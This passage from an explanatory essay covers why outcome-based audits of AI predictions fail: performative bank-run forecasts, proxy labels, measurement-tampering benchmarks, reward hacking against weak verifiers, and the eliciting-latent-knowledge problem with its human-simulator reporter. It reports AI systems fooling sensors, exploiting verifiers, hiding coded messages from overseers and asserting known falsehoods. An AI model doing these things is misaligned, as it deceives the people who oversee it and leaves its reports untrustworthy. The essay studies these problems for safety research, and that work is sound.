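A fair backtest of 25-year forecasts needs a model that has learned nothing from the past 25 years. Developers could train one on older text alone, but it would be a different model from the one people want to rely on today, so its record would show only indirectly how good today's model is. Training a model on past events in the order they happened doesn't solve this, as Paleka and colleagues explain, because the model has already learned about the events just before each one it predicts. It therefore practices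 only short-range forecasting.

### When conditions change

Even if backtesting worked perfectly, the auditor would still have to assume that the next 25 years will resemble the last 25 in the ways that matter.

In two hypothetical worlds, a power grid has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year for the next ten years. The annual risk then stays at 0.1% in world A but rises to 5% in world B because the grid has come to depend on a new technology. The chance of a collapse within 25 years is about 2.5% in world A and 54% in world B. But the records for the first ten years have the same distribution in both worlds, so, as with the unchecked claims, auditors can't tell the two worlds apart during that period.

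Reweighting past cases can correct for a different mix of grids, but the problem here is that the same grid's risk changes over time. Defensive forecasting can handle changing conditions, but only by offsetting errors in forecasts whose outcomes are already known. A system that issues a 25-year forecast every month would issue 300 of them before it could check the first.

Recent forecasts of AI progress were wrong for roughly this reason. In the institute's tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of only 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four tests of AI ability, while experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened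 over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record in geopolitics, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) discuss American school districts that use software to predict which pupils will fail to graduate. If the software correctly identifies a pupil at high risk and the school then helps her to graduate, the prediction looks wrong. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. Long-range warnings are especially open to this because people have decades to act on them.

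The opposite case is worse for a test based on outcomes, because a forecast that makes itself true passes. Suppose an AI system publishes the chance that each of 1,000 sound banks will fail within a year. Depositors leave their money in a bank if the forecast is below 50% and rush to withdraw it otherwise. Without a run, 2% of banks fail, and with a run, 99% do. If $\hat{y}$ is the published forecast, the true probability of failure is

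$$p^*(\hat{y})=\begin{cases}0.02 & \text{if } \hat{y}<0.5\\ 0.99 & \text{if } \hat{y}\ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

If the system announces a 2% chance of failure for every bank, about 20 fail, and if it announces 99%, about 990 fail. Either way, each bank fails with exactly the announced probability, so outcomes drawn from the system's predictions have the same distribution as the real ones. No distinguisher can tell the two apart better than chance, however much computing power it has.

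The same is true if the system says 99% for some banks and 2% for the others, whichever banks it picks. A developer could have it forecast the ruin of a competitor's bank, and the system would still pass. The forecasts would even be honest, since anyone who knows how depositors react should expect them to come true.

A scoring rule doesn't help here, for the same reason that it rewarded the hospital's adviser for recommending the more predictable treatment. The expected Brier score is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for a 2% forecast of a run and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for a 99% forecast, so a system trained to minimise the score would do better by causing the run. Kim and Perdomo point out that, in general, a loss designed for accuracy doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good.

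They show that OI can still be useful if the predictor gives a probability for every decision that someone might make about a case, instead of one probability per case. Here the decisions are the forecasts that someone might publish. For each bank, the predictor should give a 2% chance of failure after a reassuring forecast and a 99% chance after an alarming one. A regulator who wants to prevent failures can then see which forecast to publish.

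Kim and Perdomo extend OI to this setting and use it to prove that omniprediction is possible here too. A single predictor can guide decisions almost as well as the best benchmark rule for each of many goals, including contradictory ones such as raising and lowering the chance of the same outcome. As in ordinary OI, the predictor's size doesn't depend on how complicated Nature is.

Their algorithm needs data from randomly assigned decisions to learn such a predictor. For the banks, somebody would have to pick sound ones at random, announce that they were about to collapse, and record what happened. The theory also assumes that each decision affects only the outcome of its own case, but depositors who see one bank fail may rush to withdraw their money from the next. Nobody can randomise across cases when a forecast concerns a whole country over the next 25 years, because there is only one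 such country and it will go through those years once.

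## Why can't it check claims about hidden states of the world?

A jeweller keeps a diamond in a vault with a camera inside. Each morning an AI system reports how likely it is that the diamond was there overnight. Whether it was there is already settled, unlike the sea wall's condition in 2075. But nobody opens the vault, so the record contains only what the camera showed.

The diamond's presence is a *latent variable*, a fact that influences the record but isn't in it. The camera's picture is a *proxy label*, a recorded value that the auditor uses in place of the ground truth. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a fact can be latent for one observer and visible to another. Sunshine, for example, is latent for someone who reads a weather report that lists only temperature, rainfall and wind. A fact may be latent even for someone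 who has the raw data. A drone's operator may receive the same laser scans as its software but not know what shapes they represent.

### What the test rewards when the record is a proxy

Suppose the diamond was in the vault on 900 of 1,000 nights, and the camera showed it there. On the other 100 nights, an employee had borrowed it. On 40 of those nights he taped a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, and on the remaining 60 the camera showed an empty vault.

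If nothing on file distinguishes one night from another, the right report is a 90% chance every night. One possible distinguisher outputs 1 whenever the recorded outcome is "diamond".

| System's report | Outputs 1 on the camera record | Outputs 1 on drawn outcomes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every night | 94% | 90% | 0.04 |
| 94% every night | 94% | 94% | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the auditor fails the system that reports the true 90% and passes the one that overstates it as 94%. Training on the Brier score, where lower is better, would also favour the 94% report, because it averages 0.0564 against the camera record and the 90% report averages 0.0580.

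A system with perfect knowledge would fail the test too. Suppose it works out from the door's lock when the diamond was gone, and reports 100% on the 900 nights when the diamond was there and 0% on the 100 when it wasn't. A distinguisher that looks for a 0% report and a diamond on camera would output 1 on 4% of the real records and never on the drawn ones. The system could pass by also reporting 100% on the 40 nights with the photograph. The correction procedure follows the record, so it would push the system's reports for those nights toward 100%.

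The camera is wrong on 40 of the 100 nights when the diamond is gone, which are the nights the jeweller most needs to know about. It sounds like a better proxy than it is because it is right on 96% of all nights.

The auditor can't detect the problem from the camera record, which would be the same if the diamond had really been there on all 940 nights. If we assume that tampering affects at most 5% of nights and only adds a diamond, the true figure is between 89% and 94%, but the auditor can't confirm that assumption from the record.

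Proxies can also fail without tampering. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If auditors check a system's answers against another station, the system does best to stop relying on the gauge, but if they use the jammed gauge for the check, it has to report no wind even during a gale.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar result about training. Developers often reward a language model whenever an automatic checker, called a verifier, accepts its answer. The paper shows that even a complete log of the training, including the model's parameters and every verdict, has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. A monitor that uses only the log therefore raises an alarm equally often in both cases.

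In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. By the end of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the shortcut easy to learn, partly by including wrong answers of this kind in the model's earlier training, so the result shows how far a proxy can diverge from the truth, but not how often this happens.

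Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that learns to score as well as possible will report the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. (When the evaluator is a person, such a system is a *human simulator*.)

Research on AI systems often relies on proxies as well. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the internal activations of language models for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The paper scores the monitor against labels from another language model, GPT-4o, which it treats as ground truth. The scores, between 0.76 and 1 on a scale where 1 is perfect, therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o, and the monitor would lose points for catching a case that GPT-4o had missed.

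### Two imperfect tests in two populations

Vets often have no perfect test for a disease. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes a cattle farm where about 1% of the animals had tuberculosis. A blood test correctly identifies 91% of infected animals and 96.5% of healthy ones, but an animal on this farm that tests positive has only a 20% chance of being infected, because healthy animals are so common that they produce most of the positive results.

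To calculate that 20%, vets need to know the test's error rates, and measuring those seems to require a perfect test for comparison. The statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates without one, using two imperfect tests in two populations.

Suppose a company has 1,000 vaults in each of two cities. Every vault has a camera and a scale, and nobody knows how accurate either is. Nobody opens any of the vaults. This example ignores chance variation to keep the arithmetic simple.

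| Camera shows | Scale shows | Vaults in city A | Vaults in city B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond | 494 | 731 |
| Diamond | Empty | 86 | 89 |
| Empty | Diamond | 126 | 99 |
| Empty | Empty | 294 | 81 |

Each city supplies three independent numbers, because the fourth follows from the total of 1,000. Three numbers from one city can't determine the five unknowns: the share $\pi$ of vaults that contain a diamond, and each instrument's *sensitivity* $Se$ (how often it shows a diamond when there is one) and *specificity* $Sp$ (how often it shows an empty vault when there is no diamond). The second city adds three more numbers but only one more unknown, its own share of vaults with a diamond, so there are six numbers and six unknowns.

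If the two instruments make their errors independently, the share of vaults where both show a diamond is

$$Se_1\,Se_2\,\pi+(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)(1-\pi).$$

The first term covers vaults where both instruments are right, and the second covers vaults where both are wrong. The other rows of the table have similar formulas. Solving the formulas together gives a share of 60% in city A and 90% in city B. The camera's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, while the scale's are 90% and 80%, respectively. For city A, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.494, as in the table.

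*Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives Hui and Walter's general rule that estimating the error rates of $R$ tests requires at least $R/(2^{R-1}-1)$ populations. Two tests need two populations, and three tests need one. For a single test the denominator is zero, and no number of populations is enough. The jeweller therefore could not work out the camera's error rate from its readings alone, however many vaults had one.

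The method depends on three assumptions:

- The instruments' errors are independent given the true state. Once we know whether a vault contains a diamond, the camera's reading tells us nothing more about the scale's.
- Each instrument is equally accurate in both cities.
- The share of vaults with a diamond differs between the cities. If it didn't, city B would only repeat city A's numbers. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can work very badly when the shares are merely similar.

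Even then, a second solution fits the table exactly. In it, 40% of the vaults in city A and 10% in city B contain a diamond, and both instruments are usually wrong. The camera, for instance, shows a diamond in 10% of the vaults that have one and 90% of those that don't. This is the first solution with "present" and "absent" swapped. The calculation finds two kinds of vault but doesn't show which kind has the diamonds. To choose between the solutions, we have to assume the instruments are right more often than chance, which is usually easy to accept for a camera or a blood test.

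### Shared errors and tampering

Now suppose a thief has replaced 100 of the diamonds in city B with replicas that look and weigh the same. City B then has 800 vaults with diamonds, 100 with replicas and 100 that are empty. The instruments respond to a replica exactly as they do to a diamond, so the table doesn't change, and the calculation still gives 90% for city B when the true share is 80%. Hui and Walter's method recovers the hidden state that both instruments respond to, and here that state is "diamond or replica".

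The replicas violate the first two assumptions. Of the 200 vaults in city B without a diamond, half contain a replica that tends to fool both instruments. Both instruments wrongly show a diamond in 41.5% of the 200 vaults, compared with 27.5% if their errors were independent. The camera's accuracy also differs between the cities, since it wrongly shows a diamond in 50% of the vaults without one in city B but only 10% in city A. The auditor can't detect either violation from the table, because solving for the six unknowns uses all six of its numbers and leaves none to test the assumptions.

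Shared errors are common even when nobody causes them deliberately. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that different tests often measure the same substance in the body, or all work less well on mild cases. It warns that ignoring shared errors can bias estimates of accuracy and prevalence. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* covers four tests for a disease of sheep and goats. Two measured the same biological process, so the researchers added a term for the correlation between those two tests' errors.

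Lewis and Torgerson point out that every such term is another unknown, so it requires more tests, more populations or outside knowledge. Researchers can sometimes get that outside knowledge from the biology of the tests. Thieves are harder to model because a thief who knows about both instruments will try to fool both.

### The measurement tampering benchmarks

If developers train an AI system to make sensors show good results, it could learn to manipulate the sensor readings instead of achieving the results. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing methods that try to detect this.

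One collection consists of short programs in which a "vault" is a list that initially contains an object called Diamond. Each program has code meant to protect the diamond and code meant to steal it. Three measurements at the end check the vault's shine, its hardness and a printed description of its contents. Some programs remove the diamond but leave all three measurements looking normal, for example by adding an equally hard rock and rewriting the functions that report the shine and the contents. Roger and colleagues call such a case a *fake positive*, and use *real positive* for a case where the measurements look normal and the diamond is still there.

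They first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the program, then tried to turn it into a detector for the diamond itself. They used a *trusted* set of simple programs that never tampered successfully, so the measurements matched the truth. They also used an *untrusted* set, in which 10% of the programs were fake positives and 40% were real positives, but gave the detectors no information about which were which.

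The method that did best on most of the collections uses examples of failed tampering. If someone hacks only one of two cameras, the footage from the two will conflict. Roger and colleagues therefore trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input, to separate programs with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. They hoped it would also recognise tampering that had falsified all three measurements.

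They scored each method by its AUC, here the chance that it would rank a random real positive above a random fake one. The probe scored 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on a collection of stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit and sometimes deceives the auditor instead. On a third collection, about properties of texts, it beat simple methods but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. On the fourth, about whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method beat the simplest ones. The last two collections have no cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence, which may be why the probe did worse on them.

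Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) ran the probe again in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It scored 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories, and was still the best method on both. Daniels and colleagues suspect the higher scores come from chance differences in how the underlying model was trained, and they caution against comparing them directly with the old ones.

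Their own method, ACE, doesn't use measurements from the untrusted set. It trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted programs but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one then predicts whether the measurements show a diamond, and the other predicts whether the diamond is actually there. Tampering in these collections only makes a missing diamond look present, so when the classifiers disagree, the one that outputs "missing" should be the one tracking the diamond itself. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault programs but did less well on the stories. It has to assume a minimum share of cases on which the two classifiers should disagree, and they may disagree about some irrelevant feature.

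These methods do better than the camera record alone because they add information and assumptions. Both start from a trusted set where the truth is known. The probe also needs tampering that sometimes fails visibly, because otherwise it would have no conflicting measurements to learn from. The programs and stories were fixed in advance, so no system was trying to evade the detectors. The language models were also tiny by current standards.

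Roger and colleagues could score the vault detectors only because they could check whether the diamond was still in the list. For the stories, even the ground truth was a proxy, because GPT-4 decided both what the auditor would find and whether the money was really in the bank.

### Opening the vault and waiting for a telescope

An auditor can make tampering harder by adding instruments. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a language model judged which of 40 AI agents' runs involved reward hacking. The model received the task, a transcript of the agent's actions and the result. It was right only 36.4% of the time, missing most of the runs that involved reward hacking and flagging most of the others. To determine the correct answers, the researchers also used evidence from outside the transcript, such as the grading program's source code and records of whether an attempt had affected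 the reward.

But each new instrument only adds another proxy. If a thief can fool all of them, the record is still the same whether or not the diamond is there.

But opening the vault puts the ground truth in the record. If the jeweller opens it without warning on 500 nights chosen at random, he should find about 20 on which the camera shows a diamond that isn't there. He can then test the AI system's reports against what he found on all 500 nights, and the 90% report will do better than the 94% one.

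Moya and colleagues did the equivalent with their digit task. They checked a random quarter of the answers that the verifier accepted and used the results to correct the training. The model then got 95.2% of its answers right, compared with 2.2% without the checks. Checking every accepted answer raised accuracy only to 97.2%. The checks worked because somebody could establish the right answer, which is easy for digits.

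A state that nobody can observe now may become observable later with a better instrument. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, a latent variable that became observable. Astronomers had long known that Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, and in the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at the predicted place and found Neptune within one degree of it. Until then, an auditor could have checked a claim about Neptune's position only indirectly, through the motion of Uranus. Astronomers had seen Neptune many times before without recognising it as a planet, so their records contained the observations without the right label.

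A similar inference later went wrong. Percival Lowell concluded from apparent irregularities in the orbits of Uranus and Neptune that there must be another planet further out. When Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930, it seemed to prove Lowell right. The discovery of Pluto's moon in 1978 let astronomers calculate Pluto's mass, which was far too small to have caused the irregularities. Astronomers had observed Pluto directly, but for 48 years that observation was a misleading proxy for Lowell's claim.

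The prediction of Neptune could be checked later because the planet was still there when Galle looked. But a better camera installed next year won't show whether the diamond was in the vault last night, unless its absence left some trace. Friedl and colleagues expect developers will probably never be able to observe every fact they want to ask an AI system about.

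## How does this limit lead to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

An AI system may know some of the facts that its developers can't observe. If they could train it to report those facts honestly, they would no longer need to see every outcome themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) called the problem of how to do this *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). Their report of the same name, published by the Alignment Research Center, explains it with a more automated version of the jeweller's vault.

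### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building with sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. An AI system operates the machinery. Its main component, the *video predictor*, takes a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record if the system takes those actions. People judge the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

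Many possible action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. One sequence might let a thief put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and walk out with the real one. An accurate video predictor would predict footage of a safe diamond, and the system could choose that sequence because the footage looks good. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to depend on the system never finding a way to fool every sensor.

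An auditor can test the video predictor with OI, at least for the plans the system carries out. The camera's later footage is recorded, so distinguishers can compare it with footage drawn from the predictions, as they can with Farina and Perdomo's rainfall model. But passing the test shows only that the system predicts the camera's footage well, including what the camera will show after someone has tampered with it.

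### Two reporters with the same training loss

Developers can ask about the diamond itself by adding a *reporter*, a second output of the network. The reporter takes the video predictor's internal computation as input and answers questions such as whether the diamond is in the vault. Developers train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, including clumsy thefts and obvious tampering, and hope it will then answer honestly in situations that nobody can judge.

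Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* answers from the video predictor's own model of what is happening. If that model tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond in it and checks whether the diamond is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person would conclude from them.

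| Situation | Diamond | Person's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A flawless fake image hides the theft | Gone | Present | Gone | Present |

The developers train on situations like those in the first three rows, where they can trust the human labels. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that such training doesn't favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner thinks is true. The developers could distinguish the two reporters only when their answers differ, and in those situations they can't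 tell which answer is right.

### The same problem in terms of OI

In OI terms, a case is a question together with the footage and actions, and the outcome is 1 if the human label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". A flat "yes" from the reporter is a prediction of 100%, and a flat "no" is 0%.

On the training questions, both reporters give each question's actual label a probability of 100%, so outcomes drawn from their predictions are always the same as the real ones. Every distinguisher therefore has zero advantage against either reporter, even with unlimited computing power.

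Access to the code doesn't change this. An auditor who read the human simulator's code might notice that it contained a model of human judgment, and would have good reason to worry. But knowing this wouldn't help the auditor tell real outcomes from drawn ones, so the human simulator still satisfies OI at all four levels of access.

The earlier impossibility argument used one predictor and two worlds with the same record, whereas here two reporters in one world agree on everything in the record.

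Adding hard questions to the test would make it worse if people still supplied the labels. As with the camera record, the test would then fail the direct translator for answering correctly and pass the human simulator.

### What the system may already know

Nobody knows yet whether the sea wall will be standing in 2075, and perhaps nobody could know how the dead patient would have fared without the drug. But in the SmartVault, the information may already be inside the system. Suppose the thief's screen stays up for a week and then rips in front of the camera. If the video predictor forecast the rip, its internal computation must have represented the screen in some form.

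The two-worlds argument allows that a system's code might contain traces of unrecorded truths. These traces are the system's latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding a training method that makes the system report this knowledge, and a good reason to believe that the method works.

Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge. They list signs that, taken together, make it hard to deny that a system knows its answer is wrong:

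- The question is about a plain fact in the world, and there is no doubt about what it means.
- The system can predict how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases.
- Some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact.
- That feature is part of the reason its predictions are accurate.

A system might predict footage of a diamond because it has represented a thief planting a fake, but still report that the real diamond is there. Such a system shows all four signs. The ELK report considers only clear cases like this one.

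Even a perfect scoring rule wouldn't be enough, because it gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only about forecasts that someone will score. Friedl and colleagues compare this with an auction designed so that bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, which works only if the auctioneer hands over the object. After training, people want honest answers from an AI system even though nobody will reward or penalise those answers. So developers need to know how the system's behaviour will generalise from the questions they scored to those they can't score.

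Language models can already assert things they know to be false. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed developers' instructions to make such assertions. A human simulator would produce falsehoods without being told to, even if every instruction and training label had been honest.

### The builder and the breaker

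Christiano and colleagues study ELK as a game between two researchers. The *builder* proposes a way of training the reporter, and the *breaker* describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a reporter that lies. The situation must be consistent and clear, but it can be unlikely. They set this high standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after systems surpass people, leaving too little time to find another. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

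One proposal is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the camera shows. A person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels what really happened. If the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, the operator might exploit one while the observer checks a few others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer would get this case wrong, unlike the direct translator.

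The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, one who remembers to check all 100 flaws. This reporter matches every label the operator can produce. But if the AI system later corrupted the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no human understands, the ideal observer would miss the tampering, and so would the reporter.

Better labels don't ensure that training produces the direct translator, so the builder can try to make training favour it even when both reporters fit the labels. A penalty on complexity might eliminate the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The breaker points out that the human simulator's size depends only on the human's model of the world, while the direct translator has to grow with the video predictor's model. If the video predictor represents the vault as a vast number of atoms, working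 out from them whether there is a diamond could require a more complex reporter than imitating a person would.

The builder's more ingenious penalty applies to reporters that rely on late steps in the video predictor's computation. The predictor must compute that a theft happens before it can compute what the footage will show, so the direct translator can answer as soon as the theft appears in the computation, whereas the human simulator needs the predicted footage.

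To defeat this, the breaker imagines a careful thief who first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if he is certain that nobody will notice. Once he has hacked the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point finishes earlier than an honest one.

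### The reporter that uses a random seed

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to take the role of builder and submit proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, according to its *ELK prize results*.

Several proposals started from two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator must give the same answer in both because it uses only the footage and actions, while the direct translator gives different answers. So developers could reward a reporter for answers that vary with the video predictor's internal state.

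The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that starts a random-number generator. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think it 90% likely that the diamond was safe. The reporter scrambles the internal state into a number between 0 and 1, then says "stolen" if the number is above 0.9 and "safe" otherwise. Its answers differ between worlds with the same footage, but they have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

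These answers are like the substitute outcomes in the definition of OI, except that they come from a person's probabilities. If those probabilities satisfied OI for every distinguisher people could run, nobody could tell the invented answers from true ones by comparing the two sets.

A stronger version of the proposal rewards the reporter only if its answers help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the video predictor's internal state. Scrambled answers are hard for the second system to use. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that no person can check, and so pass useful information to the second system without telling people the truth.

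The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that blocked the simple codes. It could still defeat these proposals, but only by assuming that a reporter could efficiently hide information in its choice among many consistent stories about the world, which it considered a substantial extra assumption. In the original report, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

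### ELK as a causal diagram

The builder-breaker game relies on informal descriptions, but in 2026 Friedl and colleagues stated the problem in precise mathematical terms. They use computer code as their running example of hard questions. An AI system reads a program and says whether it is correct, and a human engineer judges the answer. The engineer can assess ordinary programs reliably but would miss a bug that someone had deliberately hidden.

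They represent this with a *causal influence diagram*, a set of variables connected by arrows that show what influences what. Some variables describe the world, some are decisions and some are rewards. The code example needs four:

- $Y$ is whether the program is correct.
- $D$ is the system's answer.
- $E$ is the engineer's verdict on the program.
- $U$ is the reward, which is 1 if $D$ matches $E$ and 0 otherwise.

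A variable is *observable* for a decision if an arrow runs directly from it to the decision, which means that whoever makes the decision knows the variable's value. Otherwise, it is *latent*. ELK is concerned with whether a fact is latent for the people asking the question. Since developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe, a diagram with a latent $Y$ has no arrow from $Y$ to $U$.

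The diagram can also represent changes in the world, such as a switch from ordinary programs to deceptive ones. Friedl and colleagues call a system *robustly capable* if it would earn the highest possible expected reward after any such change.

Their definition of honesty separates the actual world, $\mathcal{M}^*$, from the system's own model of the world, $\mathcal{M}^A$. If $\mathbf{pa}^D$ stands for everything the system observes when it answers, then the answer $y$ is honest if

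$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\quad\text{for every possible answer }\hat{y}.$$

A system is honest if it gives the answer it considers most likely. The answer is truthful if it equals the actual value of $Y$. This definition of honesty covers flat assertions, not stated probabilities, so a system that considers a program 51% likely to be correct is honest if it says "correct".

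### When honesty and truthfulness coincide

Friedl and colleagues use two football referees to separate two causes of honest mistakes. One referee can't see whether a player is offside, so he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he does so because he lacks information. The other referee has linesmen who are always right, but he overrules them because he wrongly believes they have been bribed. His mistakes come from an error in his model of the world.

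If we remove both causes, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Suppose that the system's observations always determine the right answer, and let $\delta$ be the most expected reward the system loses, under any change in the world, compared with the best possible system. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that a system with a small $\delta$ must have learned a nearly correct causal model, whose probabilities are off by at most some constant $c$ times $\delta$. The right answer has a true probability of 1, so the system must give it a probability of at least $1-c\delta$. Once $c\delta$ is below one half, the right answer is the system's best guess, and an honest system will state it.

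This would let developers train for honesty by rewarding the truth, without a theory of what the system believes. But the first condition is so strict that linesmen who are right 99% of the time don't meet it, and neither do a vault's sensors if a replica exists that gives the same readings as the diamond.

### Mistakes that a system can learn

The engineer's verdicts can go wrong during training in two ways. Friedl and colleagues say that the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, for some question in training, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the system observes:

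$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E=y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\;\ne\;\arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D).$$

Here $\arg\max$ picks out the value with the highest probability.

Suppose some training programs have a bug that the system always recognises, but the engineer approves 80% of them. The system is rewarded 20% of the time if it honestly says "incorrect" and 80% of the time if it says "correct". Any system that learns to maximise its reward will therefore say "correct". This is an example of the theorem on learnable mistakes, under which every robustly capable system is certain to be dishonest.

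If the engineer approved only 30% of these programs, the honest answer would earn a reward 70% of the time, and the engineer's mistakes would do no harm. This is true only if the system has to say whether a program is correct without giving a probability. A system that stated probabilities and learned from Brier scores would score best by giving these programs a 30% chance of being correct, even though it knew that all of them had the bug.

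### The impossibility theorem

Now suppose the developers leave out of training every program that the engineer might misjudge, so the engineer makes no mistakes. The goal of saying whether a program is correct and the goal of saying what the engineer would conclude then lead to the same best answers on every training question.

A system that pursued the second goal perfectly in all circumstances would earn a perfect score in training. If the training method does not favor any of the systems with perfect scores over the others, it may produce this one. When somebody later shows it a program with a well-hidden bug, the two goals require different answers, and the system answers "correct" although it knows about the bug. More generally, the impossibility theorem states that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, a training method that is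 *indifferent* between robustly capable systems may produce a human simulator instead of an honest system.

Together, the two theorems leave the developers with a dilemma. If they include the deceptive programs and the engineer usually misjudges them, the labels train the system to be dishonest. If they leave those programs out, the labels don't determine how the system will answer questions about them. To avoid both problems, the developers need either another source of correct labels for the hard cases, such as a proof that a program works, or something other than labels.

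### How much does the theorem rule out?

The paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is stronger than its theorem. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may output either. If the developers' method is indifferent between an honest system and a dishonest one, it follows almost immediately that they may get the dishonest one. The proof adds that such a dishonest system exists and that no training score would expose it.

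The word "may" also leaves the frequency open, so the theorem holds whether indifferent methods produce a human simulator nearly every time or once in a million times. To find out how likely a human simulator is, developers would have to run experiments or study the training process.

The theorem is narrower than the abstract's description of it, which includes every training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour. A method can score only behaviour and still tend to produce simple or fast systems when several fit the data equally well. If developers knew that this tendency favoured the direct translator, their method wouldn't be indifferent, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The builder tried to create such a tendency by penalising complexity and computation. The theorem formalises the breaker's first victory, over plain training on easy questions, but doesn't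 settle the later rounds. It also doesn't rule out methods that give feedback on a system's internal computation, which the paper suggests as a topic for future work.

The analysis makes several other assumptions:

- The system, the developers and the world share one set of variables, and every question refers clearly to one of them.
- The system is never mistaken about what it observes.
- The evaluator has a correct model of the world and goes wrong only through lack of information. Friedl and colleagues call this overly optimistic.
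- Questions concern the values of variables, and not, for example, what causes what.
- For the result on when honesty and truthfulness coincide, and for the theorem on learnable mistakes, the system's answer must not affect anything else that its reward depends on. The bank forecasts that caused their own outcomes would break this condition.

Most of these assumptions make the developers' task easier. This strengthens the impossibility theorem, because developers with a fallible model of the world and a system that thinks in unfamiliar terms would hardly do better. But the encouraging result, that capable and well-informed systems are honest exactly when they are truthful, could fail if the assumptions are false.

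### When the system's concepts don't match ours

The assumption of shared variables leaves out *ontology mismatch*, which Christiano and colleagues came to see as a central difficulty of ELK. An *ontology* is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world, and a mismatch occurs when the system's ontology differs from ours.

A mismatch can be harmless. If the video predictor describes the vault in terms of atoms, there is still a definite way to calculate from the atoms whether a diamond is present, however long it takes. As a worse case, Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that makes good long-range predictions about society from principles that never mention individual people's beliefs or preferences. They worry most about models whose inner workings are so messy that people wouldn't recognise any concepts in them.

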